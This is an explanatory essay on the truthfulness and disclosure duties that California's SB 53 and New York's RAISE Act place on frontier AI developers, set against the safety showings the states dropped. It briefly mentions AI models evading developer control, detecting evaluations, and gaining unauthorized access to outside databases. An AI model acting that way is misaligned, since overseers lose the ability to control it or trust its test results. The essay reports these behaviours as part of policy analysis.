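# Truthfulness duties in place of safety showings in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

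## The two laws and whom they cover

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (short for Responsible AI Safety and Education) regulate companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Both deal with a narrow set of very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Both require developers to publish how they manage these risks, do what they published, and report certain incidents to the state. Both also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the risks or how they manage them. Neither requires a developer to show a regulator, or anyone else, that a model is safe enough to release.

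The larger developers were voluntarily publishing documents of this kind before either legislature acted. The California Legislature called this an industry best practice in the opening findings of SB 53, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The policy archive AGORA reproduces these findings in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding, and both states made publication compulsory.

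### How the laws came about

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a more demanding bill aimed at the same class of models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Newsom then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, and a California State Assembly analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's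 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature took up the amendments on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

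Here "the RAISE Act" means the amended text unless stated otherwise. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, but many summaries of the original are still in circulation. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), for example, correctly describes the original as a law for "large developers" that had spent over $100 million on computing. A summary by the law firm Jones Walker describes a ban on *knowingly* false statements, protection for employees who raise concerns, and a list of reportable incidents that includes any unauthorized use of a frontier model. None of these provisions is in the law that takes effect in January.

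Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also requires yearly independent audits, as NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) and ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported.

### Frontier models and their developers

California and New York use almost identical definitions; New York's are now in the state code as New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Thirty thousand processors, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^26 in under six weeks.

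The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. So a developer can't stay under the threshold by training a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and treating further training as separate. If a developer uses a very large model to write training data for a small one, neither statute addresses whether the computing used to produce that data counts toward the small model's total.

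A **frontier developer** is a person, which includes a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power for it. Because intention is enough, the law covers a developer from the start of the training run, which may be months before there is a product. The developer must itself use the computing power or intend to, so a firm that lightly adjusts someone else's finished frontier model seems to fall outside the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine reaches a similar conclusion about companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. For example, a bank that runs its customer service on a frontier model has no duties under either law.

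A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue can come from any source, so a small AI laboratory that belongs to a big retailer is "large" from the day it starts its first frontier run. An independent start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes large only on 1 January 2028, however capable its models are before then.

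The thresholds use computing power and revenue as stand-ins for capability and resources, partly to spare smaller companies. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need separate legislation. SB 53 therefore directs the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the three definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department can only make recommendations, and changing the thresholds requires a new act of the Legislature.

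The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research by accredited New York colleges and universities. SB 53 has no such exemption or geographic limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that it may therefore reach developers outside California. I do not expect New York's limit to exclude many developers, since a model on general sale in the United States will almost certainly be operating in New York.

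### Catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the two laws depends on the term **catastrophic risk**. In both statutes it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to one of two harms: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model has to be doing one of three things:

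- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would, if a human had done it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also does not count if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, or from harm that a frontier model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to that harm. Under a separate provision, a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property, so a stock market crash set off by a model does not by itself count as relevant damage.

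The second item on the list applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write malicious code, directs the attack itself, and shuts down a group of hospitals, and 60 patients die. The toll is high enough, but people supervised what the model did, so the second item does not apply. Neither does the third, unless the model also escaped someone's control. If the gang had instead given the model a target and left it alone for a week, the same deaths would fall within the definition. Much ordinary use falls between these cases, with a person setting the task and glancing at the results now and then, and neither statute defines "meaningful" oversight.

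The single-incident requirement also excludes many harms from the definition of catastrophic risk. Ten thousand separate frauds that together cost $2 billion do not qualify unless someone can show that they were one incident. Discrimination, job losses and harm to individual users' mental health, in their usual forms, do not qualify either. A developer's claim about how its model treats a distressed teenager is therefore not a claim about catastrophic risk, and the truthfulness duties in these two laws do not cover it, though other laws may.

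Both legislatures set the size of the harm at 50 people or $1 billion, but the definition gives no number for its likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable" and "material". A developer can't tell from the definition whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is material, or a one-in-ten-million chance. Each developer initially has to decide that for itself.

Here too the statute is more reliable than the summaries. Wiley Rein's otherwise careful alert adds a condition to the third item, requiring that a model evade control in a way "that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, those words are part of the definition of a critical safety incident. Evading control can count toward catastrophic risk without that showing, though the harm at stake must still be large enough.

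### What each law requires, and of whom

To *deploy* a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, and neither does a developer's internal use, however heavy. A developer can therefore use a new frontier model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report, although a large developer must still cover internal use in its framework and in its summaries to the state.

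| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves | Owed to whom in California (SB 53) | Owed to whom in New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Write, publish, implement and comply with a document on ten listed matters; review it at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website | The same |
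| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add more | Publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified frontier model, at or before deployment; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and other steps under the framework | The public, on the developer's website | The same |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence; the developer specifies any other schedule | The DFS office, in confidence; the office must agree to any other schedule |
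| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report each critical safety incident; if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Cal OES, within 15 days of discovery | The DFS office, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Truthful statements | All frontier developers; large ones also as to their frameworks | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also none about implementing or complying with the framework | No particular recipient | No particular recipient |
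| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | File details of identity, offices, certain owners and contacts; renew every two years, or sooner after a material change or a transfer of the model; pay a share of the office's costs | No such duty | The DFS office |

Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The DFS office is a new unit in New York's Department of Financial Services.

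A frontier developer below the revenue line has few duties. Its transparency report needs only seven items, none of which concerns danger: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but in both states the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers.

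For large developers, the framework is the central requirement, and the two acts word it slightly differently. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. The two duties are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster treats them as identical, but a vague framework that passes in California might not pass in New York. A developer that wants one document for both states would do well to write it to New York's wording.

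The public sees only part of what developers produce. Developers must post their frameworks and transparency reports on a website, and they may meet the transparency-report duty with a system card, the longer document commonly published with a new model. They may redact either document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state, and both acts exempt them from public-records requests. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a danger or a violation, while the RAISE Act has no such protection.

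New York's disclosure statement is the nearest thing to a license in either law. Without a current one, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The DFS office (the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) had opened registration by mid-November 2026, ahead of the 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But the statement's listed contents are the company's names, addresses, major owners and three people to contact, so a developer can complete it without having tested anything.

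That could change, at least slightly, without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the DFS office prescribe what else the filing must contain and authorizes it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as providing information after an incident or delivering frameworks to the office. Cal OES has no comparable general power to write rules.

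## Proving safety and telling the truth as two kinds of duty

Before passing these laws, both states considered bills that came closer to requiring proof that a model is safe. Those bills and the laws that replaced them differ over who should lose when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Courts face the same kind of question in ordinary lawsuits.

### Who loses when nobody knows

The **burden of proof** determines who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It consists of the burden of production, which is the duty to present some evidence on a question, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince whoever decides the question. A party whose evidence is too weak can meet the first burden but fail the second.

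Courts do not search for the facts themselves, as *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* points out, so some rule has to assign that job. If nobody brings evidence, the party with the burden of proof loses, whether that is the plaintiff or the defendant.

The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under its "true doubt" rule, the US Department of Labor used to award benefits to sick coal miners in such cases. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 1994 in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, and from then on a miner could lose with the same medical evidence that would have won before the ruling.

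When a statute does not assign the burden of proof, American courts usually place it on whoever is asking for relief. *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about the schooling of a boy with learning disabilities, involved a statute that did not assign the burden (opinion on Wrightslaw). The Court placed it on the family, who were challenging the school's plan. SB 53 does not assign the burden for its truthfulness duties either, so the state would presumably have to prove that a developer broke them.

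Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model, and no one knows whether it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If the developer must prove safety first, the model stays in the laboratory. If the state must prove danger, or if the law only prohibits false statements, the model goes on sale. Under the false-statement rule, later proof that the model was dangerous all along would not be enough for the state to win. The state would have to show that the developer made a false or misleading statement about it.

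### Safety showings and safety cases

A **safety showing** is a legal duty to establish with evidence that a model's risk is acceptable before training, using or releasing it. In its full form, the developer has both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. A **truthfulness duty** is a legal duty not to make materially false or misleading statements about risk or its management, however large or small the risk is. A developer can meet a truthfulness duty while selling a dangerous model if it describes the danger honestly.

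A **safety case** is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company can write one voluntarily, or a law can require a safety showing to take this form. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil installations since the 1990s.

For a frontier model, the main claim might be that selling access through a website will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the model refuses dangerous requests, that the company notices and cuts off users who get around the refusals, and that nobody can easily steal the model. Each needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge each separately, for instance by pointing out that the people testing the refusals had only a week. The argument also depends on the stated use. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers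 that make up the trained model), anyone could train the refusals away, and most of the argument would fail.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, started close to a full safety showing and became looser as it moved through the Legislature. As introduced, State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) centered on a "positive safety determination". Before training, a developer had to decide whether it "can reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability". Covered models were, roughly, those at today's frontier threshold or with similar performance. A hazardous capability made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had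 to exclude the possibility that the model "may come close" to such a capability, allowing for a safety margin and for changes others might later make to the model.

The bill let developers reason by comparison, since a model can't be tested before it exists. A developer could make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a determination. The developer then had to certify the basis for its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office that had no power to approve or reject the model.

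A developer that could not make the determination could still go ahead, but under heavier duties. It had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and test the model after training. It could not start training, or later release the model, while an "unreasonable risk" of one of the listed disasters remained.

This middle course would have mattered in practice. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's working group. A company in that position could hardly have sworn that it had ruled out a hazardous capability, but under the introduced bill it could still have released the model if the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

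The determination did not survive. By the summer of 2024 it had become a "limited duty exemption", and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed eliminating that and adding outside audits. Further amendments removed the perjury penalty and the new office, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The version that reached Newsom's desk, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), relied instead on "reasonable care", the standard that courts apply in negligence cases. Its main requirements were these:

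- Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It had to record its tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".
- The developer could not release or use the model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such a harm.
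- A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year, with the first due within 30 days after release. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them.
- From January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions.

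In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended this version by arguing that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". That is right if "prove" means persuade someone. No official would have reviewed the evidence before release, and if the Attorney General had sued, the state would probably have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable.

The burden of producing evidence would have fallen on the developer. Releasing a model without assessing it would have broken the law, whether or not the model was dangerous. In judging reasonable care, a court would also have considered the "quality and rigor" of the developer's investigation, so declining to investigate would not have helped the developer. The final SB 1047 therefore required a partial safety showing, because the developer had to gather the evidence but the state still had to prove its case.

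New York's RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it, also prohibited deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted in National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The 2026 amendment removed that prohibition.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

SB 53 left out most of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown capability, the duties before training and the yearly audits among the provisions that were dropped. People sometimes describe what remains as a requirement to "be transparent about safety", a phrase that covers several different duties. A law can require a company to establish a fact, disclose what it knows, do what it said it would do, or avoid misleading people. A company can breach any one of these duties while meeting the other three.

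| Duty | Where it appears in SB 53 | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| To establish a fact | Nowhere directly | None possible |
| To disclose what one knows | Publishing the frontier AI framework and any material changes to it; the transparency report; the internal-use summary; incident reports; the description of redactions | Testing a model for catastrophic risk under the framework and leaving the results out of the transparency report |
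| To do what one said | The duty to "implement" and "comply with" the framework | Skipping a test that the framework promises |
| Not to mislead | The ban on materially false or misleading statements, with its good-faith exception | Describing a failed test as a success |

The first row is empty because the Legislature worded the disclosure duties as if developers already make assessments, without requiring them to make any. In the statute, which AGORA reproduces, the transparency report must summarize assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework, and the internal-use summary covers "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) similarly describes the bill as setting no particular standards for the disclosures and requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic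 risks.

The Legislature knew that disclosure would not be enough. It ended its findings in SB 53 by stating that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Due care is close to the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required, but findings impose no duties, and no operative section of SB 53 uses the phrase "due care".

The duty to "comply with" the framework goes well beyond truthfulness. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing before every release, then announces on its website that it will skip the testing this time because a competitor is about to launch. Every statement on the website is true, but the developer has still broken SB 53. The compliance duty can also force a developer to find things out, since it must run the tests it promised, but the developer decides which tests to promise.

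### A developer that admits it has not tested

A large frontier developer might release a new model and state plainly in its transparency report that it never tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the final SB 1047, releasing a model without an assessment would have been a violation in itself, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene before anyone was hurt, but SB 53 has no equivalent provisions.

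The developer has probably met its disclosure duties, because it has no biological assessment to summarize and has told the public so. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold would not have to mention the missing assessment.

Whether the developer did what it said depends on its framework. If the framework promises biological testing for every new frontier model, a developer that skipped the testing has broken its promise, and admitting this is no defense. If the framework says that the company tests only for cyberattacks and relies on outside scientists to raise biological concerns, the developer has kept its word. A regulator might object that such a framework does not describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, since the definition of that risk includes biological weapons. The state would then have to show that the framework is incomplete, without any statutory minimum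 for testing to support its case.

The developer also has not misled anyone, as long as the rest of the report doesn't contradict the admission, for example by calling the model "thoroughly evaluated" on the first page.

So a developer could lawfully release this model in California if it had written its framework carefully enough. The law relies on customers, insurers, journalists, and legislators to react to the admission. Customers might buy from someone else, and legislators might decide that SB 53 is too weak.

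### Drug approval and securities disclosure

American law has used both approaches for decades. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, with evidence from trials that the company arranges and pays for. If the agency lacks enough information to tell whether the drug is safe, it must refuse the application. A drug can count as safe and still cause harm, so the FDA accepts severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill.

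Securities law imposes a duty to tell the truth. A company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus covering prescribed subjects, and it is liable for material misstatements and misleading omissions. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not decide whether the shares are a good investment. A company with no revenue and an unproven product can sell shares if it clearly discloses those facts.

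SB 53 resembles securities law much more than drug approval, but it lacks an important part of securities law, the requirement that independent accountants audit a public company's yearly financial statements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Readers of a transparency report therefore have only the developer's account of its own tests and any outside evaluation the developer chose to arrange.

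The two settings also differ in who bears the loss. An investor who reads about a risk can decline the shares or pay less for them. A person who catches an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped make it, or read its transparency report. Bommasani and colleagues, comparing AI with seat belts and tobacco, acknowledge that individuals "cannot meaningfully 'opt out' of societal-level impacts" once AI systems are in wide use. Disclosure protects people best when the people at risk read the warning, and most people at risk from catastrophic harms do not.

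Pesticide regulation, one of the working group's examples of successful regulation, is closer to drug approval. American agencies evaluate pesticides through toxicity studies that cover human exposure and long-term ecological effects, and they can grant conditional registrations so that farmers can still get a product they need. But pesticide regulators have accepted methods for measuring the danger and AI regulators do not, and much of the case for SB 53 depends on that difference.

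### The case for "trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, the law should draw on what developers know about their own technology, and others should be able to check their claims. The working group took no position on any bill, but *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), from Senator Scott Wiener, used the phrase to present SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, is a long study of how to carry out the approach. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the working group's report and the Carnegie study, so the study is better evidence of what the approach's supporters think than of whether it works. The argument for the approach rests on three premises.

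The science is too uncertain for a safety standard. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A state that demanded proof of safety today would have to accept weak tests or set a standard nobody could meet. If it accepted weak tests, people might mistake a passing result for a guarantee of safety.

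Much of Newsom's complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was about scope, though the message is often cited for this premise because he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He thought SB 1047 could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has much the same limit. Newsom also called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", so he was not arguing for disclosure alone.

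Burdens of proof exist to decide who bears uncertainty, so uncertainty alone doesn't favor either side. If the tests are too poor to show that a model is safe, an honest report of those tests cannot show it either. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that readers may take pre-release tests as assurances of safety, and that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. The weakness of the tests is a good reason not to write a numerical passing mark into a statute, but a much weaker reason to reject the final SB 1047, which named no particular test and required only reasonable care.

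Frontier developers know the most about what their models can do, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give this as the reason SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management. If officials wrote the tests themselves, the tests would probably soon be out of date.

The working group's own historical examples show the danger in this. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. But even when motives are good, superior knowledge is a common reason for giving a party the burden of production, because that party can produce the evidence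 most easily. If developers know their systems best, they should do the testing, which is compatible with a law requiring it.

Bommasani and colleagues also write that "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", and conclude that independent assessment is essential. This makes the "verify" half of the slogan very important, and that is where SB 53 is weakest. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but SB 53 does not require the developer to hire one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues maintain that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. They also write that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that much of the verification has yet to be arranged.

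**Evidence should come before rules.** Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Rules adopted early may turn out to be useless, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence now, through published reports and incident reports, that legislators can use if they later need stricter rules.

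Disclosure spreads existing evidence well but is less effective at creating evidence that nobody has an incentive to gather. The FDA has data on new drugs largely because companies cannot sell them without running trials. By contrast, the developer in the example above, which tested nothing and said so, has added almost nothing to knowledge of biological risk.

Supporters can reply that publicity will create the incentive. Bommasani and colleagues predict a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because everyone can see which companies have not, though they say this depends on outside verification as well as disclosure. Voluntary disclosure before SB 53 was poor. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 47 percent for transparency about risks and 31 percent for transparency about measures to reduce them. Compulsory publication should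 raise those figures, but a company can score well by being open about a weak safety program.

Bommasani and colleagues also discuss the charge of "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that takes the place of real change. They answer that governments should have a concrete plan for analyzing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. SB 53 provides for yearly reports on incidents and employees' complaints, and yearly advice on the law's definitions, but it sets no date or test for deciding whether disclosure is enough.

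That omission matters more as evidence accumulates, because the argument for collecting evidence first becomes weaker. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support that argument, write that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become "serious, documented concerns". They cite models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and they conclude that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

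## What makes a statement materially false or misleading

Each law's ban on false statements is only a few lines long and covers both what a developer chooses to say and what it must publish. California's is in section 22757.12(e) of its Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. Neither law defines "statement", "materially", "misleading" or "good faith", so courts will have to define them.

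### The words of the ban

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" posed by its own frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. A second prohibition, which applies only to large frontier developers, covers false or misleading statements about a developer's "implementation of, or compliance with" its frontier AI framework.

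The two rules overlap, because a framework is by definition a set of protocols for dealing with catastrophic risk. The rule on frameworks is still useful to the state when a model turns out to be harmless. Suppose a large developer announces that it ran the biological tests in its framework when it had skipped them, and later testing shows that the model has almost no knowledge of viruses. The developer could argue under the rule on risk that there was never a "foreseeable and material risk", and so no catastrophic risk to lie about. A court would probably reject that argument, because the state would then have to prove a model dangerous before punishing a lie about testing it. The question hardly arises under the rule on frameworks, because the state needs to show only what the company promised in its framework and what it did.

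Both rules apply to any "statement", wherever the developer makes it. A materially false or misleading statement in an interview, a blog post, a sales call, testimony to legislators or a confidential summary sent to Cal OES can break the law, just as one in a transparency report can. The state doesn't have to show that anyone believed the statement or lost anything because of it, although investors who sue over a company's false statements usually have to show both.

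The developer itself has to make the statement. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over what it contains and whether to communicate it. If California courts took the same view, a developer would be responsible for an outside evaluator's overoptimistic conclusions if it copied them into its own system card, but not if they appeared only in a report the evaluator published independently.

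The rule on risk covers a much narrower range of subjects than of statements. A developer can lie about a competitor's model, or about one of its own models below the computing threshold, without breaking it. The developer can also lie about harms too small to count as catastrophic risk, which begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose a company's tests show that its model gives working instructions for poisoning everyone at a dinner party, and the company denies it. If a dozen deaths is the realistic worst case, the denial is not about catastrophic risk. The state could argue that a model able to help poison a dinner party can probably help poison a subway station, and for chemical weapons that may well be true. It could not make that argument against a company that lied about how often its model helps with ordinary fraud. Consumer protection law may still apply to such lies.

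### The good-faith exception

The two prohibitions do not mention what the developer knew or intended. Read alone, they would punish a company for an honest scientific mistake. The **good-faith exception** exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The table applies both conditions to statements that were materially false when the developer made them.

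| | Reasonable under the circumstances | Unreasonable under the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | **Exempt.** A company tests a model competently for help with biological weapons, finds none and says so. A year later, outside researchers find a way to get that help from the same model. | **Not exempt.** A chief executive sincerely announces that the model cannot help, after one afternoon of testing and against the advice of the company's biologists. |
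| Dishonest | **Not exempt.** Competent tests point to a low risk. The chief executive privately believes a dissenting scientist who thinks the tests missed something, calls the risk low anyway, and the scientist turns out to be right. | **Not exempt.** The company knows that the model failed a test and reports that it passed. |

Dishonest but reasonable statements will be rare in practice and hard to detect. Honest but unreasonable statements matter much more, because a developer that makes a careless statement can't defend itself by showing that it believed what it said. SB 53 requires something close to the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required, but in describing a model rather than releasing it. A developer therefore needs grounds for calling its model safe, which will usually come from testing, but this part of the law doesn't require any grounds if the developer makes no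 claim about safety.

The exception covers statements that were honest and reasonable when the developer made them, so a later discovery does not turn such a statement into a violation. Neither legislature addressed old statements that stay online. If a company posts "we found no evidence that the model can help make a weapon" in March and finds such evidence in June, a court would have to decide whether leaving the page up counts as making the statement again. A cautious company would correct the page once it found the evidence.

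The exception also applies only to the ban on false statements. A large developer that leaves out the results of an assessment can still breach its duty to publish them, even if it honestly and reasonably thinks it has published everything required. New York also bars large developers from submitting false information in the disclosure statement they file with the DFS office. In the text published by the New York State Senate, that rule does not require the falsehood to be material and has no good-faith exception, though it concerns matters such as names and owners.

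### Who has to prove good faith

Even if the state has to prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, the developer may have to prove that the exception applies. Neither act assigns that burden, but California's usual rules would probably put it on the developer. Under section 500 of the state's Evidence Code, each party generally has to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense. In *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore* (2010), the California Supreme Court put the burden of proving a statutory exemption on the party claiming it. SB 53's structure fits this rule, because the exception is in its own paragraph after the prohibitions. The rule would also be practical, since the developer holds the test results and the messages that show what its executives believed.

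A developer could cite the bill's history in response. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from two and a half weeks before Newsom signed the bill, explains that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" one that was honest and reasonable. On that reading, the state has to prove dishonesty or unreasonableness as part of the violation. But elsewhere the committee describes the change as "exempting" such statements, so a court could cite the analysis for either reading.

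SB 53's protections against retaliation against employees give the developer another argument, though it is weaker than it looks. Once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The developer could argue that the Legislature therefore knew how to put a burden on developers and did not do so for false statements. But the employee provision also requires stronger evidence than civil cases normally do, and lawmakers had to write that down if they wanted it. Their silence about false statements may mean only that the ordinary rules apply.

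Who has the burden of proof would matter most where records are poor. Suppose a company called a model's risk low, the model turned out to be dangerous, and the tests behind the claim were so badly documented that a judge can't tell whether relying on them was reasonable. If the developer has the burden, it loses, which gives every developer a reason to keep good records, whereas putting the burden on the state would let the developer benefit from poor ones.

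### How the two states arrived at the same wording

California's ban originally lacked the exception. After the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, the Legislature narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. By 5 September 2025 the amended bill contained the exception. The committee's list of other changes shows that the Legislature also folded a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into "catastrophic risk", which affects what a developer can lie about.

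New York replaced its original ban with the same text. According to Jones Walker's summary in National Law Review, the original ban covered only *knowing* falsehoods and omissions in documents produced under the act.

| | New York's original ban | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Large developers | All frontier developers on risk; large ones also on their frameworks |
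| State of mind | The developer must know | No knowledge required, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| Where the statement appears | Documents produced under the act | Anywhere |
| Omissions | Named in the ban | Not named, though an omission can make a statement misleading |

The amended New York text, in section 1421(4) of the General Business Law, has the same two prohibitions as California's, on the same developers and subjects. Its good-faith exception differs from California's only in a point of wording that should not change its effect. New York's ban "shall not apply" to an honest and reasonable statement, while California's "does not apply".

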